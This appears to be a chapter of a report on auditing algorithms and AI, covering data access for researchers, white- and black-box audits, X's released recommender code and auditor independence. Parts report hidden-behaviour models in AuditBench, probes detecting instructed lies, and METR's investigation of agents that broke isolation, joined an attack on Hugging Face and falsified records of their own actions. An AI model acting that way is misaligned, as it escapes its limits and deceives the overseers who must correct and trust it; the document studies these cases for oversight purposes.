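Platforms have argued that their data are highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them negligently. The Cambridge Analytica scandal lends this argument some support. An academic used an app to collect the data of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it, and passed it to a political consultancy. A person with 50 followers may not expect a university to store her posts, and someone who deletes a post usually wants it gone. Hackers can also steal each new copy of the data. Platforms also have to pay staff to build research interfaces and answer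 applications.

Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X was selling equivalent access for $5,000 a month, so the data can hardly be too sensitive for vetted researchers. This is a strong answer to X's objection to sharing public posts. If X could protect users' privacy through its contracts with paying customers, it could put the same conditions in its contracts with universities. The sale does not show that users had agreed or that the access was safe, but X would struggle to cite privacy as a reason to exclude only the people who don't pay.

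The price also suggests that X's real loss from giving researchers free access may be revenue. At $60,000 a year each, a few dozen research teams that might otherwise have paid would bring in millions of dollars. But few academics could afford that, and X would lose no revenue by giving free access to those who would never have bought it.

The reply is weaker for the internal data that paragraph 4 covers. X's sale of public posts does not show whether it is safe to share a record of everything a person watched, which could reveal her health or sexuality. For such data, the regulator can require researchers to work on a secure system from which they cannot copy individual records. The European Commission also says that platforms should not restrict researchers' analytical tools or make researchers delete data unless the regulator's terms of access include this. Under paragraph 12, by contrast,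 TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever is no longer available, including posts that TikTok itself removed for breaking its rules.

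## What inside access shows that outside testing cannot

Under Article 40, researchers can request internal data that includes records no sock-puppet account could collect. The strongest argument for cooperative oversight makes the same distinction for algorithms in general, holding that auditors can't answer some questions from outputs alone, however many they gather. If this is right, the fourth premise fails for those questions, and outsiders need either the organisation's consent or a legal power to answer them.

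### Kinds of access

Suppose a company sells software that accepts or rejects job applicants. Each row of the table adds a kind of access and gives a question that can't be answered with only the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What the auditor sees | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Acceptances and rejections | Does a woman's name on a CV lower the chance of selection? |
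| Scores | The number behind each decision | Does the software reject women narrowly or by a wide margin? |
| Model internals | The model's weights and intermediate calculations | Does the model infer an applicant's sex when the CV does not state it? |
| Training data | The past cases from which the model learned | Did those past hiring decisions favour men? |
| Documents and staff | Test reports, emails and interviews | Did managers know about the gap before they sold the software? |

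An auditor can have the access listed in a lower row of the table without the access in the rows above it. METR's investigators worked in OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the main model involved and had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance.

Researchers often call full access to a model "white-box" and partial access to its inner workings "grey-box". *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documents and other information about how a company built and uses a system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean access to the logs and instructions of a system in use. A business that runs another company's model typically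 has these, so an employer could show its logs to an auditor even if the software vendor refused to help, unless its contract forbade this.

*Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators of the most advanced models rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documentation about training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests matching access to risk. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update, while a much more capable model might call for grey-box access and substantial information.

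### The case against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues argue mainly that auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If one input in a million makes a model fail, 10,000 random queries have about a 1% chance of including such an input. Finding no failures therefore does not prove that the model is safe. With access to the internals, auditors can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of guessing.

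Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might change its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for signs of this. White-box access lets her check whether anything in the model's calculations reflects the user's politics. If she finds nothing, she has stronger evidence that the chatbot does not tailor its answers to users' politics, though her method may have missed something.

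Outputs also do not show which part of a system produced them. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because its developer trained the model to refuse, or because a separate filter blocked the answer. Even a model that refuses without a filter may still have the dangerous ability, and further training on a few examples can bring it back. Auditors who can retrain a copy of the model can check for this. Access to training data can reveal other problems. Researchers have found child abuse material that earlier users of popular datasets had overlooked.

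Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the model, or work at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors work on site.

These arguments show what auditors could do with more access, but current tools do not always let them do it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue raw text supplied by a second AI model, and did not use the model's internals. None of the tools that read or altered the internals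 did as well, and one designed to steer the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

This is a serious objection to the idea that white-box access automatically makes an audit better. However, the investigator often used its tools badly or failed to draw the right conclusion from the results, so it may have missed evidence in the model's internals. The most successful tool also needed a way to submit text outside the usual chat format, which a company need not offer to the public. In an earlier exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only ordinary access did not. The data may have helped the successful team more than the weights did.

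### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access on three audit tasks while also varying the number of queries and the computing power. In each task the auditor was a probe, a neural network much smaller than most modern AI models. A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers, and researchers call the layers in between "hidden". The probe first received only the audited model's answer, then also its score or word probabilities, and then the values from one hidden layer after another, working back from the output. The researchers varied computing power by changing the size of the probe, and they ran every combination 64 times.

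The probe estimated a model's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a model selects 50% of one group and 40% of the other, the gap is 0.10. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

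Inside access added little because the gap between the two groups is measured from the outputs. The benefit of computing power may partly come from the method, since the probe had to learn from examples how to estimate a gap, whereas a human auditor can subtract one group's average from the other's.

**Altered evidence.** In the second task, which used 1,500 small models, the developer sometimes replaced a model's real answer with a different but plausible one. The researchers measured how often the probe rated an altered answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.50 and perfect detection 1.00. When the probe saw only the answers, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the model's scores added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

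Access was therefore decisive, though an average of about 0.69 is still far from reliable. That average includes single-query audits, which hardly beat guessing. Adding queries improved the results up to about 100 queries.

Testing in secret also protects an auditor, as in the Volkswagen case, because the company doesn't know which answers to alter. The result therefore matters most for cooperative audits, where the company knows what the auditor is asking and may run the tests itself, as Amsterdam's staff did.

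**Lies.** The third task used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Their instructions told them either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple statements. In one case Llama, a model made by Meta, replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of food. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction. These are the average results for the largest probe, on the same scale from 0.50 to 1.00:

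| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

One hidden layer gave most of the benefit. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

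In the table, a probe with word probabilities and 1,000 transcripts did about as well as one with only the text and 3,000 transcripts. If a company refused to reveal the probabilities, an auditor could therefore make up for this by collecting three times as many transcripts. But a probe with access to the first hidden layer did better with 100 transcripts than the text-only probe did with 3,000. These trade-offs vary between models. For Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave slightly better results than 100 with a hidden layer.

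A company and an auditor could use such figures to negotiate. In a fairness audit, a company that wants to protect its model could offer more queries instead of access to its internals, though an outsider can often make those queries without asking. When answers were altered, no number of queries tried in the experiment made up for seeing only the model's final answers.

However, the probe did much worse on kinds of lies it had not seen in training, and a real auditor seldom knows in advance how a model will deceive people. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More access sometimes lowered the score further. When Llama lied by choosing a wrong answer for a user who mentioned a harmful purpose, the probe scored 0.57 with word probabilities but 0.49 with all the hidden layers, probably because the extra detail had tied it more closely to the lies in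 its training data.

The first two tasks also differ greatly from a real audit. Their models took five numbers as input and had only 56 neurons in their hidden layers, and the researchers generated the data and knew the right answers. A hiring system may combine a large model with filters, cut-off scores and a recruiter's judgement, and no auditor has a thousand similar systems with known gaps to practise on. The experiment can't show how many queries an audit of such a system would need. The researchers also didn't test access to weights, training data or documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much those would add.

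### When inside data misleads

The quality of the data matters as well as the kind of access. *Access Denied* simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether people on parole would reoffend and the other whether people had public health insurance. It then degraded the data in ways a company might defend on privacy grounds.

An auditor who received only the totals of right and wrong decisions for each group could measure the gap between groups accurately, even after the organisation added some random noise to protect individuals, provided the sample was large enough. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used totals like these in 2021 to examine the childcare benefit algorithm, and its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

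Synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) did much worse. Wherever the real data showed a gap between groups, the synthetic data understated it, and one method made every model look fair. Removing an important input before the auditor ran the model could also hide a large gap. The auditor might not notice, because she often doesn't know which inputs the model uses. Thousands of detailed records from a company could therefore be less useful than a small table of accurate totals.

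### What X's published code leaves out

Publishing code might seem to avoid these problems, since anyone can read it. X released parts of its recommender in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. In a November 2026 study, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who also measured the gaps in the platforms' research interfaces, audited the updated code, which runs to about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, using AI models to help search the code and checking every claim themselves. They sorted the components into four classes:

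| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | A rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The penalty for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III, interface only | A request to a system outside the release | The labels that Grok attaches to posts |
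| IV, opaque | Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into people's feeds |

At 13 points, the running code could not be traced further because it depended on something X had not released, such as the ranking models, Grok's prompts or the switches that determine which components run.

In the ranking stage, a model that X left out of the release predicts how likely the viewer is to respond to a post in each of 15 ways, such as liking it or replying to it. The code multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. But all the published weights are zero, because X sets the real ones elsewhere. Anyone who ran the code with the published weights would give every post a score of zero. A reader of the code can see that X considers replies, but not whether a reply counts for more than a like.

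X's released code includes filters that remove posts Grok has labelled as spam, gore, adult content or violence, but not the definitions of those labels. The filters are off by default, and the release does not show whether X has switched them on. An auditor who had Grok's prompts and weights might still get a different label by running the model again, so she would also need the labels that X had stored.

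Bekavac and Mayer accept that trade secrets and the risk of gaming explain some of the omissions. X had also left old code in the release, which contained 36 references to missing settings. These would have looked like further omissions if the researchers had not checked whether the current recommender still used that code.

The audit still found things that outside testing probably would not have. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying, "verified" authors by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those explicit boosts no longer run, but an author's verified status is still an input to the ranking model, with an unknown effect. The code can also label a post's political leaning and log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and nothing in the release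 contradicts this. If so, a sock-puppet account could not detect the label, because it would not change the feed.

In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported that this version also lacked the weighting factors and the ranking model's internal parameters. A computer scientist quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) called it "redacted".

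People outside X have learned what its recommender does by studying its results. A study in *Nature*, summarised by Nature Asia (2026), found that X's algorithm showed users more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets. Researchers could not have learned this from the published code, but they also could not tell from the study which weight or model was responsible. They can use Bekavac and Mayer's list of missing parts to make specific requests under Article 40.

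Complete code would reveal much more about a fixed-rule program such as Spain's BOSCO, as long as it is the version the government runs.

### Which questions need access

| Question | Can outsiders settle it alone? | Access that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing one detail of a case change the result? | Yes, if they can submit cases | None |
| How large is the gap between groups of real users? | Sometimes, with donated data or public records | Accurate totals for each group |
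| Did the company alter its answers for a test? | Often, by testing in secret | Model internals |
| Why does a gap exist? | Rarely | Training data, model internals and settings |
| Is the system free of a rare but dangerous failure? | No, though they may find one | Model internals, without a guarantee |
| Did the company know about a harm? | Only if someone leaks the evidence | Documents and staff |
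| Why did the system reject this person? | Rarely | Her data and the procedure the company applied to it |

The fourth premise therefore holds for the first question and often for the next two, but it mostly fails for the rest. Better outside tests would do little to change this, because the missing evidence is inside the organisation.

Whether that access should be voluntary or required by law depends on how much the answer could harm the organisation. A company may let an auditor look for the cause of a fault it wants to fix, although the auditor may give up some independence in return. The company has much less reason to hand over emails showing that its managers knew about the fault and sold the software anyway. A regulator or court that can demand those emails is more likely to get them. CK's question also needs compelled access, because Dun & Bradstreet gains little by explaining her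 score.

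## Whether an auditor who depends on the organisation can be independent

A company that lets an auditor inside usually chooses the auditor and supplies the evidence, and it often pays for the work too. Cooperative audits are worth much less if an auditor in this position can't reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it. Discussions of auditor independence tend to concentrate on money, but a company can influence an audit in five ways:

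- By choosing the auditor, it can hire a lenient one or replace a strict one.
- By paying, it can give the auditor a reason to please it.
- By setting the questions, it can avoid those with embarrassing answers.
- By controlling the evidence, it can hand over records that aren't typical.
- By controlling publication, it can hide or edit a bad result.

An auditor can be free in one of these respects and dependent in another, as four cases show.

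| | Pymetrics audit, 2020 | Meta's election studies, 2020 | EU platform audits | METR at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the examiner? | Pymetrics, by contract with a university | Meta worked with scholars from an earlier data-sharing project | The platform | OpenAI |
| Who paid? | Pymetrics, through a grant to the university | Meta paid for the studies, but not the academics | The platform | METR took no fee, but used free credits from OpenAI |
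| Who set the questions? | The auditors, within agreed limits | The academics, but Meta could reject some designs | The law | METR and OpenAI together |
| Who controlled the evidence? | Pymetrics | Meta | The platform, which must give access | OpenAI |
| Who could publish? | The auditors, after 30 days | The academics | The platform, which can remove confidential details | METR, after redactions by OpenAI |

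### Pymetrics and HireVue

Pymetrics told employers that every hiring model it deployed met the four-fifths rule, and in 2020 it hired a team from Northeastern University to check this. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe the audit's unusually careful terms in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, and they put the contract and budget online. Pymetrics paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings, so it could not withhold payment after a bad result. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company. They agreed to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it publicly, but they had the final say over what they published.

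The auditors then tried to defeat the fairness checks. Pymetrics trains each model on the game results of a client's best employees, so a dishonest client might, for example, have one person play 50 times and pretend to be 50 people. The auditors could not produce a biased model without the software flagging it, whatever data they invented. But nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the checks and releasing a model anyway. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

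The auditors also found that some groups of players had more missing data than others. Pymetrics filled these gaps with the typical value for all players, which could have distorted the fairness results. The auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still passed at the cut-offs pymetrics normally used.

Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though according to the paper they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The agreed limits on what the auditors could examine mattered more to the audit's independence. The auditors promised not to challenge the four-fifths rule as a measure of fairness and not to test for bias against combinations of race and sex, although New York City's hiring law now requires such tests. Pymetrics had been interested in these combinations, but US regulators did not recognise them, and the company might have faced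 a legal dispute if it had chosen a less accurate model to meet an unofficial standard. The auditors also did not investigate whether pymetrics' games predict job performance.

Above all, the audit covered only the tests that pymetrics ran before it deployed a model. Those tests used past players who had stated their race and sex, rather than the people who later applied for the job. The records that Bommasani and colleagues obtained years later cover real applicants, and about 11% of positions showed a significant gap for Black applicants. The two findings are compatible, because a model can pass with one set of people and fail with another. But regardless of how pymetrics paid for the audit, anyone who took "passed" to mean that it treated real applicants equally would have been wrong about some positions.

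HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, drew a much broader conclusion from a narrow audit. In January 2021 it announced that the consultancy ORCAA had examined its assessments and that they worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution who read the report, objected that it covered one use, an assessment for people early in their careers. It did not examine HireVue's facial analysis, which had attracted most of the criticism and which the company was abandoning. Readers had to accept HireVue's conditions before downloading the report.

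An auditor can do honest work on a narrow question and still help a company mislead people. The best protection is the auditor's right to publish the scope and limits of the work along with the result, as Wilson and colleagues did. Journalists and clients can then check the company's advertising against the audit.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to let academics run experiments on its platforms to study their effect on politics. Facebook (2020) said the researchers would register their plans in advance and publish in open-access journals. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), adds that Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings. The academics took no money from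 the company.

Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. In an interview in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner called the research trustworthy but said it should not be a model for others, because it had "independence by permission".

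One of Wagner's reasons is that the academics depended on Meta for their evidence. They never held the raw data about individual users. They could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but they relied on its staff to tell them what was possible. Former employees told Wagner that the staff would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who followed whom and understood that it could not have any. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

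Meta also guided the order of the 17 planned papers, so it could influence what the public heard first without having to change any paper. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on the platforms, which they expected to show the smallest effects, and the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. The academics had good reasons to agree, because experiments were also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal.

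A more serious dispute arose over one of those first papers, by Andrew Guess and colleagues. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some Facebook users saw posts in reverse chronological order while others kept the usual algorithm. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of what users saw in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally reduces misinformation.

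But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the algorithm was not in its normal state during the experiment, when Meta made 63 emergency changes to the news feed meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November and early March.

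A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, affected only the algorithmic feed and applied for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the normal algorithm would have shown *r* times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, the average over the experiment was

*r* × (40 + 51 × 0.76) / 91 = 0.866*r*

The study's result puts this average at 0.591, so *r* is about 0.68. The normal algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by about 32% instead of 41%. This figure is only illustrative, because Bagchi and colleagues measured untrustworthiness by source rather than by the method Guess and colleagues used. Bagchi and colleagues also note that election misinformation may have surged at the time, in which case the true effect of the changes could be larger.

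According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about what it did during the study, and both the company and its research partners said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions. An editor of *Science*, which published the paper, said the paper did not need a correction. Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results.

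The reply fairly answers any suggestion that Meta dictated the findings. If Meta explained the changes, the academics share responsibility for leaving them out. But the public still does not know the timing and exact effect of most of the changes. The academics had to register their plans in advance, while Meta could change the algorithm at any time without registering anything. Bagchi and colleagues observe that a company that knew it was under study could use this freedom to improve its image. They do not show that Meta did so, and Meta had an obvious reason to act against false claims of election fraud whether or not anyone was studying it.

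Permission can also lapse. No similar partnership studied the 2024 election, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*.

### The EU's annual platform audits

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The law sets what the auditors examine, and the platform must give them access and eventually publish the report. It also limits conflicts of interest. A firm may not charge a fee that depends on the result, sell related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. The platform still chooses the firm and can replace it after one report.

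For Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, the researchers compared four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accountancy firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG had audited TikTok. All four platforms had the same duties, but the auditors checked them in very different ways:

| The platform's duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
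|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how it recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Not target advertising at minors by profiling them | Said it had validated how YouTube identifies minors, without giving an accuracy figure | Relied on the age users state | Did not examine how TikTok determines age, as the Commission was investigating |
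| Not target advertising using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers cannot select such data | Pointed to contracts that make advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether TikTok blocks advertisements with banned keywords |

The ban on profiling minors applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. In Meta's audits, this was judged by the user's stated age, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult. Solarova and colleagues attribute this definition to the auditors in one passage and to Meta in another, but the auditors accepted it either way. Meta had stopped showing advertisements to users it identified as minors, which is a strong safeguard for children who give their real age.

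EY used different methods for Google's platform and Meta's, so the habits of two different firms cannot fully explain the variation. The variation also does not prove that the auditors were trying to please their clients, because the rules only require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and even an honest auditor has to interpret terms that the law leaves vague. Solarova and colleagues also read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe further tests.

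The conclusions are more worrying than the methods. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it said it could not verify something, while YouTube received positive conclusions for claims that the public report did not support with figures. If this pattern continued, a platform would do better with an auditor who expressed fewer doubts. Four reports are too few to establish one, and KPMG's candour about a paying client is evidence of some independence.

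X's first auditor wrote a critical report, and X hired a different firm for the next audit. The criticism may not have caused the change, because companies also change auditors over price or quality. But other auditors can still infer that a critical report might lose them a client, and Article 37 does not require X to justify its choice.

Being paid by the company it audits tempts an auditor to be lenient, but does not make leniency inevitable. Pornhub pays for its audits, yet its auditor has rated it non-compliant two years running. An auditor also has to protect its reputation with other clients, and may fear that the Commission will later find what it overlooked.

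### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

OpenAI kept much more control over METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in than pymetrics had over its audit. The three investigators could examine only seven agreed questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which a regulator would probably have examined first.

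OpenAI supplied all the main evidence. At first this included about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which the company had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in its draft reports that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, extending the visit from two days to six. OpenAI eventually provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used an unauthorised message board. Some of these were also in the first set.

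The investigators checked whether the transcripts from OpenAI were complete by taking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good way to test evidence from an auditee, though the copy of the message board also came from OpenAI.

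The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered some of the agents on the message board. They found that it made several errors in its analysis and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied but could not rule this out.

METR took no fee, although the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's model. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR stated that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

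In a footnote, METR acknowledges that a subtler kind of dependence affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It needs good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. This admission is more useful than a general assurance of independence because readers can see where to be careful.

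The investigation still produced findings that outsiders could not have discovered and that were unflattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the assessment also informed the company's own analysis.

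The restrictions mainly affected what the report covers. It contains a detailed explanation of what the agents did but little about the decisions of the people who built and supervised them. In late July, just before the investigation began, METR had urged AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones. It prefers that independent researchers carry out these investigations or at least review them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

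### The Gujarat pollution experiment

None of these cases shows what the same auditors would have reported under different terms. The best evidence on that comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

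They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories, and randomly put about half of the factories under a new system for two years. This changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

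Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. The repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring better people.

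The factories also cut their emissions by a moderate 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system. The dirtiest factories, which the regulator was most likely to punish once it learned the truth, made the largest cuts. More honest reports might have achieved much less if nobody had been ready to act on them.

Several changes began together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A calculation with invented figures suggests why the repeated measurements mattered. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $100,000 a year from a client and hopes to keep it for five more years, and a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor an expected $100,000. If a regulator rechecks one report in 20 and detects every false one, the fine must exceed $2 million to make dishonesty unprofitable.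 If it rechecks one in five, the fine need only exceed $500,000. Assigning the auditor at random removes most of the $100,000 cost, because the client can no longer choose whether to keep the auditor.

### Applying the experiment to algorithms

Auditors have much the same incentives when they audit an algorithm, but the remedy depends on how precisely someone can check the result. For example, a factory's emissions are either above or below the limit, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney.

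Bias audits of hiring software come closest to this. The main results are ratios that a second auditor can recalculate from the same records, and there are many employers and several competing auditors. New York City could assign the auditors, pay them from a fund that employers pay into, and receive the reports directly. This would also prevent employers from commissioning an audit and hiding the result, but it would not help with employers that never admit to using such software.

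Platform audits under the DSA are harder. Few firms can examine a service as complicated as YouTube, so random assignment would choose among a handful of candidates, some of which might sell the platform other services. A more independent auditor would still have to decide what "reasonable certainty" about a user's age means. The Commission would have to specify the tests before a second auditor could say the first was wrong. The second auditor would also need a preserved copy of the system and its data, because platforms constantly change their algorithms.

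Paying the auditors centrally would be easier to arrange. The largest platforms already pay the Commission an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them, so lawmakers could add the cost of audits to that fee. The Commission could then also choose the auditors, which would prevent a platform from replacing one it disliked.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors of the most advanced AI developers disclose their financial ties, and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. It also recommends standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they know the difficulties well but also stand to gain work from the proposal.

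The proposal's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeated measurements is an "auditor of auditors". This body would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal also defines four levels of audit, according to how much an auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the first level. An auditor at the fourth could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, so the state may have to rely on audits that still depend heavily on the company's honesty.

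Changing who pays would also have done little to make METR more independent, because it took no fee from OpenAI. METR admitted it was concerned that companies might not invite investigators again. A legal right to investigate serious incidents would remove that concern and could let investigators add questions as they learned more.

Another proposal is to place evaluators inside AI companies for long periods. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements. At one end are a few embedded evaluators with extensive access, and at the other are many outside auditors with greater independence but less access. An embedded evaluator could watch a problem develop instead of reconstructing it afterwards from transcripts the company collected. But she might also come to share the assumptions of the people she works beside, or hope that they will hire her. These are familiar worries about the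 government examiners who work inside large US banks.

An auditor's independence depends largely on who employs her. If the company can end the arrangement, she has the same reason for caution as METR, but every day instead of for six days. A public body could pay her, rotate her between companies and guarantee her access by law. It would also have to let her publish her findings, because a government may be almost as reluctant as a company to reveal them.

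## Using the threat of exposure to obtain cooperation

An auditor learns more from a company that wants to help, even when a public body pays and protects the auditor. A company has more reason to help if it expects outsiders to expose its faults anyway, so adversarial and cooperative oversight might each make the other work better. Researchers developed this idea in the 1980s and early 1990s while studying how governments regulate polluters, mines and nursing homes.

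### Scholz's enforcement game

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) asked why a selfish company would ever comply voluntarily. He started from two pollution cases in California. In one, a company and its regulator agreed on a change to production that cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have, at a lower cost. In the other, the two sides fought over a similar rule for years, until the company installed the smallest legal equipment and ran it as little as it could. Scholz put rough figures on these outcomes and added two hypothetical ones, in which one side cooperates and the other exploits that cooperation.

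| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | 100 tons less pollution, at a cost to the company of $2 million | 125 tons less, at a cost of $4 million |
| **Company evades** | 50 tons less, at a cost of $1 million | 75 tons less, at a cost of $3 million |

The company saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by enforcing every rule, regardless of what the other does. If both follow these incentives, they end up in the bottom right corner, although both would prefer the top left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

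Both sides can escape it if they expect to keep dealing with each other. The regulator can be flexible with companies that complied last time and strict with those that evaded, a strategy called tit for tat. The company then has to weigh $1 million now against higher costs later. With these figures, compliance pays if the company values a dollar in the next period at more than 50 cents today. Scholz thought an average company would value it at about 80 cents. The regulator also has to forgive, so that a company that evaded can earn flexible treatment again.

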